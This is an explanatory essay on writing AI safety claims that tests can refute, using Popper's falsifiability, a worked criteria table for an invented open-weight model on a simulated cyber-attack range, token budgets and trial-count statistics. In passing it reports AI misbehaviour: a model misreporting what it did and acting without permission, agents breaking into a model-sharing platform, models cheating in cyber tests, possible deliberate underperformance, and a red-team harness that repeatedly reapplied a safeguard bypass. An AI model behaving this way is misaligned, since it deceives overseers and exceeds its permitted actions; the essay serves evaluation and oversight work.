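# Agreeing in Advance What Would Refute an AI Safety Claim

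## What does it mean to agree in advance what would refute a safety claim?

Companies that build large AI models usually publish some assurance about a model's safety when they release it. The assurance may cover what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well the protections around it hold. Agreeing in advance what would refute the assurance means naming, before anyone runs a test, the results that everyone involved will accept as showing it is false. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper used refutability to distinguish scientific theories from pseudo-scientific ones. It matters for AI because developers now use test results to justify release decisions, and a test result provides little justification if no result could have counted against the assurance.

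Some safety claims make it almost impossible to agree in advance what would refute them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Oxford computer scientists, gives typical examples of developers' claims. One is that a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure" according to the developer's own evaluation. Another is that a model refuses 94% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

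Suppose a tester gets the model to find a flaw in the control software of a water plant. The developer can still claim "low risk", because the wording lets them reply that few people would know how to use the flaw, or that "low" never meant "none". It is hard to name a result, short of an actual catastrophe, that would refute the claim. The HarmBench claim, by contrast, would be false if someone gave the same model the same prompts, scored the replies in the same way and found that the model refused 70% of them.

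Making a safety claim specific enough to refute also makes it narrow. A model could refuse 94% of the HarmBench prompts and still be a danger to a power grid. The 94% figure also has to be a prediction of what other people would find if they repeated the test. If it only records the result of one past run, nothing could refute it except an error in the record.

### Claims, cases and thresholds

A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model or its safeguards that bears on safety and that evidence can test. This is close to the definition OpenAI published in September 2026 for the outside organisations that examine its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants a claim to state its assumptions, its limits, and the risks and conditions it covers; calling a model "low risk" hardly meets that standard, because it specifies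 none of these.

Under the Oxford definition, from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a frontier AI safety claim is a published assertion about the safety, controllability or societal risks of a highly capable general-purpose model that is likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. The claim must also be normative, meaning that it presents the model as safe enough or its risks as adequately handled. A score counts only if the paper uses it to argue that a model should be released, that a threshold has or has not been crossed, or that a safeguard is adequate.

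So a claim can fit either definition well without fitting the other. A vague assurance in a release document is a central case for the Oxford group but a poor example for OpenAI, while a precise claim in an internal file can meet OpenAI's definition but fails the Oxford one because it is unpublished. The difference makes sense because the definitions serve different purposes. Vishwarupe and colleagues want to identify the assertions that conference reviewers should scrutinise, and the vague ones need scrutiny most. OpenAI is describing what a claim should look like by the time an assessor starts work on it.

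No refusal rate shows by itself that a model is safe enough. Somebody has to judge that a given rate, such as 94%, is high enough. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers typically leave out the reasons for that judgement when they report such results. A test can refute the reported rate, but it can't refute the judgement that the rate is high enough unless the parties have also said what that judgement is based on.

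That wider judgement belongs to the safety case, a structured argument, built from safety claims and evidence, that an activity's risks are adequately managed. According to Constantin, OpenAI's version must also state its assumptions, its uncertainties and any remaining risk. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries is difficult because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. Refuting one claim in a safety case removes some of the support for its conclusion. Whether the conclusion still holds depends on how much it relied on that claim, and a well-made case would let a reader work this out before the test.

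An evaluation tests a model or its safeguards. Testers set tasks or questions, record what the model does and score the record. Small choices in the set-up can change the score. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can change with the order of the answer options, or when open-ended questions replace multiple-choice ones. A claim about a score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the evaluation that produces the score.

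A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a claim fails or a stated action becomes due. A falsification criterion is a result that the parties agree, before the test, will count as showing the claim to be false. For the refusal claim, the criterion might be that this version of the model refuses fewer than 900 of these 1,000 prompts, as scored by this rubric. The threshold in that criterion is 900, which means little without the specified model version, prompts and rubric.

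The parties to such an agreement can be developers, outside assessors or regulators. The developer builds the model and makes the claim. An outside assessor, such as METR or Apollo Research, is an independent organisation that tests the model or reviews the evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with these two and two other assessors in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A regulator is a public authority that can impose duties by law. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of models it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with assessors, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), though questions persist about how mature the science is and how independent the assessors are.

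### What a claim forbids

Popper began to worry about refutation in 1919, as he recounts in his 1957 lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, later the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations*. He had been working with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour. For example, it could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child, because the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue.

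Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that light bends towards the sun, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could photograph those stars during an eclipse and again at night, then measure the distances on the two plates. If they had found no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. A claim that a model is "low risk" has the same problem as Adler's theory, because either result can be made to fit it. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal can be taken as proof that its training worked, and if it complies, the information can be dismissed as probably available anyway.

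*Falsifiability*, a chapter of Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives the exact definition of a falsifiable theory. It starts from what Popper calls basic statements, each of which describes a single occurrence that someone could observe. A theory is falsifiable if it unambiguously divides all conceivable basic statements, true or false, into two non-empty classes: those it contradicts, which are its potential falsifiers, and those it permits.

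The word "unambiguously" matters because even the vague claim arguably has a potential falsifier or two. If a model shut down a national grid, most people would agree that it had not posed a low risk. But the claim has no clear line between results that would refute it and results that wouldn't, so nobody can say whether the water-plant result refutes it.

The definition also lets us compare claims. Suppose one developer says that its model will refuse at least 940 of 1,000 listed prompts, and another says at least 800. The potential falsifiers of the weaker claim are the counts from 0 to 799, and those of the stronger claim are the counts from 0 to 939. Every result that would refute the weaker claim would also refute the stronger one, as would 140 others. Popper held that a theory is better the more it forbids, because it runs a greater risk of being wrong. A theory is a claim only about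 the results it forbids. A model that refuses 950 prompts has passed this test but may fail a later one.

Whether a claim could be refuted is a separate question from whether it has been, and Popper insisted that the second question needs its own rules. He counted a theory as falsified only if scientists have accepted basic statements that contradict it. Because a few stray contrary observations are not enough, he also required a reproducible effect, described by a low-level hypothesis that has itself survived testing.

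Popper's demand for reproducibility carries over fairly well to claims about what an AI model generally does. An assessor who breaks through a safeguard once should be able to say how, so that others can try it. But some safety claims are about past events. Mowshowitz reports that one of the claims Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would make that false, even if nobody could get the model to do it again. Popper's demand suits universal theories, but including it in every criterion would make some safety claims too hard to refute.

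Claims about rates raise a different difficulty. If a developer says that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in the long run, no finite set of results strictly contradicts the claim, because an unlucky run is always possible. Someone has to decide how unlikely a run must be to count as a refutation. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) includes deciding whether to accept or reject probability statements among the problems that rules of method can help solve.

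### Why a criterion has to be an agreement

Psychoanalysts believed that their clinical observations confirmed their theories. In a footnote to the lecture, on page 38 of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper replies that only attempts at refutation can give real support, and that for this purpose "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The parties must agree which observable situations would mean that the theory is refuted. He then asks what clinical response would convince an analyst that psychoanalysis itself, rather than just a particular diagnosis, had been refuted, and whether analysts have ever discussed such criteria.

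Popper required the agreement to include the theory's defenders, because they most need persuading and can reject a criterion that only the critics accept. He also distinguished refuting a diagnosis from refuting the theory behind it. Similarly, a developer can give up one claim about one model ("it refuses 94% of these prompts") and keep its general confidence that its models are safe. If the parties want a result to count against that general confidence, they must say so too.

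But why does it take agreement at all, if the logic is clear? Because logic only connects statements. It tells the parties that "the model refused 700 of the 1,000 prompts" contradicts "the model refuses at least 900". It does not tell them that the model refused 700. Popper was blunt about this: nobody can ever produce a conclusive disproof of a theory, because it is always possible to say that the experimental results are unreliable, or that the discrepancy is only apparent and will disappear as understanding advances. (He went on to list the usual ways of saving a theory.)

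A developer could ask whether the assessor behind those 700 refusals tested the version that the company means to release, or whether the automatic grader mistook cautious answers for compliance. The assessor can have people grade the replies again, but people also make mistakes, and someone could check their grades too. Each answer rests on a further observation that is as open to question as the last. Testing stops when those involved decide to accept some statement and proceed from it. Popper wrote that if observers do not agree, they will continue with the tests or start over, and if that leads nowhere, they may have to conclude that the statements were never testable between them.

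For AI models, it is fairly easy to predict what the parties will dispute. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what an outsider needs in order to evaluate a claim like the one about HarmBench: the prompt set, the protocol for judging replies, the identifier of the model version and the scoring rubric. A dispute over any of these can keep a test from ending. The parties can prevent much of the dispute by settling details beforehand, for instance by agreeing that a reply counts as compliance if two of three named graders mark it that way.

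Refutation could become arbitrary if a claim is false only when the parties agree to call it false. A developer and a friendly assessor could then choose a criterion that no model would ever meet. Popper accepted that rules of method are conventions, like the rules of chess, but he set one rule above the others, which is that the others must not protect any statement against falsification. An outsider can use this rule to criticize a bad agreement, even one that both sides signed freely. The rule does presuppose people who want to find out where they are wrong, and no one can assume that of a company with a product to sell.

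An agreed criterion identifies some results that nobody may explain away, but it covers only the results that somebody thought of. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that sandboxing, the practice of running a model in a closed-off environment, is not enough by itself to contain a model. An event like that can count heavily against a safety claim whether or not it was on anybody's list.

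### Refuting a claim and acting on the refutation

A falsification criterion defines when a claim is false, but a separate rule is needed to set out what anyone must do about it. The two are easy to confuse because they often use the same threshold.

The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, and has since updated, distinguished two levels of dangerous capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needed them during development. If a developer claimed that its model was below "High" and a test showed otherwise, the claim would be false, and the framework would require safeguards before release rather than forbid it. An internal advisory group judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and management made the final decision.

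OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools even where that might be unsafe. These findings would refute a claim that the new model was at least as well aligned as the old one, but they left the release decision open. OpenAI could, for example, have released the model with fewer tools or delayed it for more training. It chose not to ship the model, and hopes to train the same base model further for later versions.

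A developer may also have to act when nobody has refuted a safety claim. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. Under a rule like that, weak or missing evidence can be enough to hold a model back. Whether it is depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A falsification criterion doesn't specify where that burden falls.

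One practical reason to settle the two rules separately is that an assessor who is well placed to say whether a claim has failed may have no authority over a release, while a regulator with that authority may lack the expertise to judge the test. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a threshold, the parties have no agreed point at which the claim fails. If decision authority is unclear, everyone can accept that an assessor has refuted the claim and still nobody will be responsible for stopping the release.

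## How is a safety claim written so that a test can refute it?

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a new model called Heron. Weights are the file of numbers needed to run a model, so anyone will be able to download Heron and run it. The developer assures the public that Heron "cannot carry out long cyber-attack tasks". Before a test could refute this claim, the developer would have to specify which version of Heron it covers, how long a "long" task is, and how hard someone has to try and fail before "cannot" is fair.

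*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, breaks such a claim into smaller ones. It starts with ways an attacker could use the model to do harm. It then derives proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for those attacks), sets the conditions for running the tasks, and connects the results to the main claim.

A proxy task for Heron already exists. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must attack in 32 steps across about 20 machines. Heron is invented, but a claim like this could be true of a real model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model. It kept pace with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled.

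Before the test, the developer and an outside assessor might agree on the page below. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers cap their number to limit how much work the model can do. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control software that testers use to run the model.

| Part | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| System | Heron's release weights, identified by a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) |
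| Behaviour | Completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones without human help |
| Conditions of use | Refusal training removed; network access given at the start; no defenders |
| Harness | The assessor's strongest agent software, with a tool that condenses the history of long runs |
| Elicitation and budget | Four weeks of tuning by three specialists, then ten scored runs of up to 100 million tokens each |
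| Measure | The number of runs in which Heron completes step 32 |
| Threshold | One completed run refutes the claim, even if it happens during the tuning weeks |
| Excluded runs | Runs in which the simulation breaks down, which the assessor repeats; completions that exploit the test software instead of the simulated network |
| Judge | Two named reviewers read the logs, and a third settles disagreements |
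| Validity | Six months from the last run, or until the price of a run halves |

If the parties leave out any row, they can read the same result in opposite ways and both be right.

### The model, the task and the setting

A model's name does not identify a system precisely enough. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The claim "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" was therefore true only of the earlier checkpoint.

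For an open-weight model like Heron, a hash of the weights identifies the exact version. An outsider can't hash a model that runs on its developer's servers, but can check its version string. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the testers recorded each provider's exact version string, compared it with the identifier returned after every call, and stopped the run if the two differed. This check works only if the provider changes the string whenever it changes the model.

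The behaviour row names a task because the length of a task is hard to estimate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human expert 14 hours, and AISI's later posts put it at 20. A claim about "tasks longer than 16 hours" would have covered the attack only under the second estimate.

The row also requires the model to complete all 32 steps. In the same AISI study, the best single run completed 22 steps, which AISI counted as about 6 of the 14 hours. A developer could call that run a failure, while a critic could say that the model got two-thirds of the way. An assessor who thinks that 22 steps is already dangerous should ask for a lower threshold before the test.

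As for the conditions of use, AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. If Heron completed the range and the page didn't mention these conditions, the developer could reply, with some justification, that real companies watch their networks. AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, found that a much newer model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The page therefore limits its claim to undefended networks.

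Testers have to remove Heron's refusal training because anyone who holds a model's weights can often reverse such training easily. A test that left it in place might measure Heron's refusals instead of its ability.

### Harness and budget

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) sorts the claims that evaluators test into three kinds and recommends a different harness for each. "Heron cannot complete The Last Ones" is a claim about capability, so testers should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. "Heron is weaker than Opus 4.6" is a comparison, so testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. "Heron's safeguards stop expert attackers" is a claim about safeguards, so testers should mount the strongest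 attack that those attackers could credibly attempt.

A test result can mislead when a developer uses it to support a kind of claim the test was not designed for. AISI caps one series of cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It interprets one score narrowly, to mean that in its set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. A developer who quoted such a score as proof that a model cannot do something would be using a test meant for comparing models to support a claim about the limits of a model's abilities.

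For safeguards, the playbook describes AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. AISI's red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a custom harness. The harness inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and kept applying it after the safeguards blocked a request. This got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI supplied. Testers who only typed simple prompts might have concluded that the safeguards held.

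OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is. This is reasonable, but it lets a developer respond to almost any successful attack by saying that no real attacker would use that many resources. The parties can rule out this response only by agreeing on the attacker's resources beforehand. The playbook acknowledges that it does not try to settle how outsiders should test claims about misalignment, such as a claim that a model does not deceive its users.

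The token budget alone can determine a test's result. AISI studied multi-step attacks by running seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get the improvement.

A claim that a model lacks a capability is weak if the developer has tested it at only one token budget. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from AISI, reports that no model it tested completed the cyber range The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have appeared to confirm that Mythos Preview could not complete the range, and the same for every other model AISI tried. In Popper's terms, the claim would have forbidden no result that the test was going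 to produce.

A claim can hold at one budget and fail at another. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If the success rate is *s* at budget *B*, and each doubling adds *k* points, the rate at a larger budget *C* is roughly *s* + *k* × log₂(*C*/*B*).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, if the agreed threshold is 20%, the claim that the model stays below it is true at 2 million tokens but becomes false at about 14 million. Two assessors who both test properly could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they used different token budgets.

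The simplest fix is to include the token budget in the claim, as in "Heron cannot complete the range within 100 million tokens." Someone still has to justify the number, and the obvious basis is what an attacker would pay. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are small sums for a criminal group, so that cap is hardly an extreme test.

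The assessor should also report how performance changes as the budget grows. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped getting further as its budget increases. If Heron stalls at step 11 and makes no progress between 50 and 100 million tokens, the claim has fairly good support. If it is still completing more steps when the tokens run out, the result is only a lower bound on its ability, and OpenAI's playbook recommends describing it that way. The developer may then say that Heron did not finish within the budget, but has no good basis for saying that it cannot finish.

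### Scoring the result

In its April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt and finished the range in 3 attempts out of 10. A developer could cite the average and say that the model typically stops ten steps short, while a critic could count completed runs and say that it takes over the whole network almost a third of the time. Other kinds of safety tests have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, found that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent result.

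The threshold on Heron's page is one completed run, because an attacker who fails can try again. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At GLM-5.2's price, a model that succeeds once in ten runs costs about $460 per completed attack. Ten runs could easily miss a rarer success, so passing the test would not show that Heron never succeeds. A completed run during the tuning weeks also counts, because it shows that the model can carry out the attack.

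*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on reporting thresholds. It is a reporting standard for the documents that companies publish about their models. It has 28 criteria, and its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. For partial credit on thresholds, a company must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability of concern. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would indicate either, justify them briefly, and state whether it defined them before or after running the test.

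STREAM requires companies to disclose when they set their thresholds, but it doesn't require them to do so before testing. McCaslin and colleagues say evaluators should define thresholds beforehand because this promotes impartiality. Yet a company that set its threshold after seeing the score, and admitted it, could apparently still earn full credit. Similarly, a later criterion asks companies to report what evidence would have falsified their conclusion and whether they had pre-registered that interpretation in public or with a credible third party. This makes sense for a standard that grades reporting and leaves the quality of the tests to others, but parties who want a falsification criterion need a rule that thresholds be set before the test.

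STREAM also distinguishes "rule out" thresholds from "rule in" thresholds. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and it calls for more testing. A score of 75% would therefore remove the developer's evidence for safety, but it wouldn't show that the claim is false. To refute the claim, the parties need a "rule in" result as well. On Heron's page, that result is a completed run. The parties would have to agree separately on whether ten failures are enough to rule the capability out.

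The page also needs a rule for excluding runs, because models sometimes cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's cyber runs. If Heron reached step 32 through a bug in the simulator, the developer would want to discard the run and a critic would want to keep it. The agreed rule discards it, but keeps a run that completes the attack through a weakness the designers overlooked in the simulated network, since real attackers look for such weaknesses. The assessor repeats runs that crash. Otherwise each crash would count as a failed attack, and an unreliable simulator would make Heron look safer.

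The page lists the judges who will read the logs and apply this rule. The judges matter even more in tests with open-ended answers. Under STREAM, a company should report the qualifications of its human graders, how often they agreed, and how it resolved disagreements. If a model grades the answers, the company should state whether anyone checked its grades against those of human graders.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until a system is decommissioned. Heron's weights won't change after release, but people will be able to do more with them as others write better harnesses. If the price of tokens halves, the money that bought 100 million will buy 200 million. STREAM asks developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over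 the next three to six months and, if they intend to open-source it, over the next 12 to 24 months as well. The expiry date also matters more for open weights because a developer who withdraws the claim can't withdraw the model.

### The assumptions behind a pass

If Heron completes the range, the claim is false. If it fails in all ten runs, the claim survives only if several other assumptions are true. *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out these assumptions and argues that regulation should require developers to publish and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. It also proposes that regulators halt AI development if the justifications are inadequate. The list is useful even without that last step, because most of the assumptions can be written down with tests of their own.

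One assumption is that the evaluators can draw out what the model is able to do. In the sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe a case where this failed. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a new harness, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure can't establish an upper bound.

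For Heron, the parties could state the assumption as a prediction that no comparable team, given the same weights, tokens and four weeks, will get Heron to complete the range. They can then hire a second team to try, ideally with a bonus for success. They can also test the assessor's harness with a model known to complete the range. If that model fails too, the harness is probably at fault, and Heron's failure is only weak evidence that it can't complete the range. Neither check can prove that the elicitation was adequate, but either could produce evidence that it wasn't.

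Another assumption is that failing the proxy task rules out the real danger. Barnett and Thiergart say this requires that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If every model that could attack a real company could also complete The Last Ones, a model that fails the range could not attack the company. The inference fails if a model could attack the company by even one route that doesn't require the abilities needed to complete the range.

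The Cooling Tower range tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at industrial attacks. Heron might likewise be stuck at step 11 but able to do steps 12 to 32, in which case a human attacker could help it past the obstacle. To test for this, the assessor can start some runs at step 12 and can try Heron on a different network with similar defences. If Heron takes over that network but fails The Last Ones, the proxy assumption is false, and its failures on The Last Ones no longer support the wider claim.

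Barnett and Thiergart also discuss the assumption that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones, early enough for developers to add protections. Developers often rely on this. The sequel describes how it can fail: the gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the interval between tests, both may arrive together, or a breakthrough may skip the expected sequence.

Heron's developer could predict that at least six months will pass between its first model to average 16 steps and its first to complete the range. AISI's results make that look optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic about two months later on 7 April, completed the range. This is only one case, but it would refute a general claim that developers can count on six months' warning, and it suggests that testing twice a year is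 too infrequent.

These checks work best for misuse by people, where evaluators only have to do better than the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and that nobody knows how to justify claiming they have. The model might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose. Under Heron's page, a completed run could still refute a claim about autonomous attacks, but ten failures would support that claim much less than they support a claim about human attackers on a fixed budget.

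### When the test is too dangerous to publish

A criterion agreed beforehand needs a date that outsiders can check. In the physics study, the testers wrote the predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts into one file before collecting data, and software recomputed the file's hash at every later change, so nobody could alter the file without leaving a visible trace. The parties can still correct mistakes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a forecast of GPT-5.4 Thinking's behaviour that its researchers registered on 6 March 2026 and revised on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The researchers did not change the hypotheses, scoring rule or statistical tests.

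Publishing everything may be unwise, however. A set of prompts that draws weapons advice out of a model is useful to people who want weapons advice. Developers can therefore object that the most important safety tests are the most dangerous to release. In their proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that a qualified independent party can examine dangerous material without making it public, as already happens in medical ethics review and when security researchers report software flaws.

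Their proposal begins with a claim inventory. Authors would list each safety claim in a paper, its scope, the material that a reader would need to evaluate it, and any uncertainty that comes from limits on access or from the way they tested the model. The scope statement covers much of the same ground as the first rows of Heron's page, including which checkpoint the authors tested and in what environment. Authors would then assign each claim to one of three tiers:

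| Tier | Who sees the material | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Everyone, with enough detail to rerun the test | Full ordinary empirical support |
| 2: Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary | Strong but qualified support |
| 3: Restricted | Nobody outside; the authors explain why | Context only, never a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

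Tier 3 is the demanding part. A developer could keep a test entirely secret, but then could not cite the result as evidence that a model is safe enough.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate Tier 2 with an invented claim that a model stays below a threshold for help with weapons, based on 2,400 secret prompts. Readers would not see the prompts, but they would learn that an imaginary panel found the claim adequately supported within its scope, with caveats. The testers had not tried the model as an agent with tools or checked whether it recognised the test. The model that graded the answers also disagreed with most human graders about 8% of the time on a sample of 200. If that rate held for the whole set, about 190 verdicts would be in doubt, which could matter a great deal for a score near the threshold.

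The answer is convincing within its scope, but the plan is small. The pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle, at 40 to 60 hours of panel time each, and would not cover reports that companies publish on their own websites. Companies could adopt part of the idea without a panel, because the dangerous material is usually in the tasks and attack methods. Heron's developer could publish the whole page in the table above, including the budget, the threshold and the judges' names, while giving an attacker almost no useful information.

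## How many tests does it take to refute or support a claim that a danger is absent?

One completed run would refute the developer's claim that Heron cannot complete the simulated network attack, because "cannot" rules out every success. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that completes the attack in 10% of runs would still fail ten runs in a row 35% of the time. Repeated failures can put an upper limit on how often Heron succeeds, but no number of them can show that it cannot succeed.

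Testing can therefore support a claim that a danger is absent only if the claim includes a rate. Suppose the developer also claims that Heron, with its refusal training in place, complies with less than 1% of the requests for malicious code in a large agreed pool. An assessor draws requests from the pool at random, and each request is a trial. By convention, a trial is a "success" if the model complies.

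One harmful answer can't refute this claim, and may even support it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a single harmful answer to 520 prompts is about seven times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. A model at 1% would usually have given about five. The parties need a rule for deciding how many harmful answers would refute the claim.

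### The test for a rate

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. Let *p* be the model's true rate, *p*₀ the threshold, *n* the number of independent trials and *k* the number of successes. The assessor supposes that the claim is false by the narrowest possible margin, so that *p* equals *p*₀, and calculates how often such a model would produce *k* successes or fewer:

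P(X ≤ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*₀^*i* × (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. If the total is 5% or less, the result supports the claim at 95% confidence. This means that a model at or above the threshold would do this well at most one time in twenty, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. The 5% is a convention, and the parties can agree on a stricter figure.

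With no successes, the sum has just one term. A model with rate *p* gets through *n* trials without a success with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Kaur credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean result on 300 trials rules out rates above about 1%. If all ten runs on Heron's page failed, they would rule out only success rates above 26%.

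The same equations give the number of trials needed for a given threshold:

| Claimed rate is below | Trials needed if none succeeds | Trials needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A developer may well prefer the longer test. If Heron's true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, there is still a 26% chance that it succeeds at least once in 299 trials and the test fails to support the claim. With 473 trials and one success allowed, that chance drops to 8%.

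A few thousand trials are affordable with chat prompts, but long agent tasks cost much more. At the $46 a run that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 299 runs of the network attack would cost about $14,000, and 29,956 would cost about $1.4 million. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them large enough for common kinds of harm, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

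### Results that settle nothing

Suppose the parties choose 300 trials and a threshold success rate of 1%. If there are no successes, the results support the claim, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would have none only 4.9% of the time. If there is even one success, the results don't support the claim well enough, because the same model would have one or none 20% of the time.

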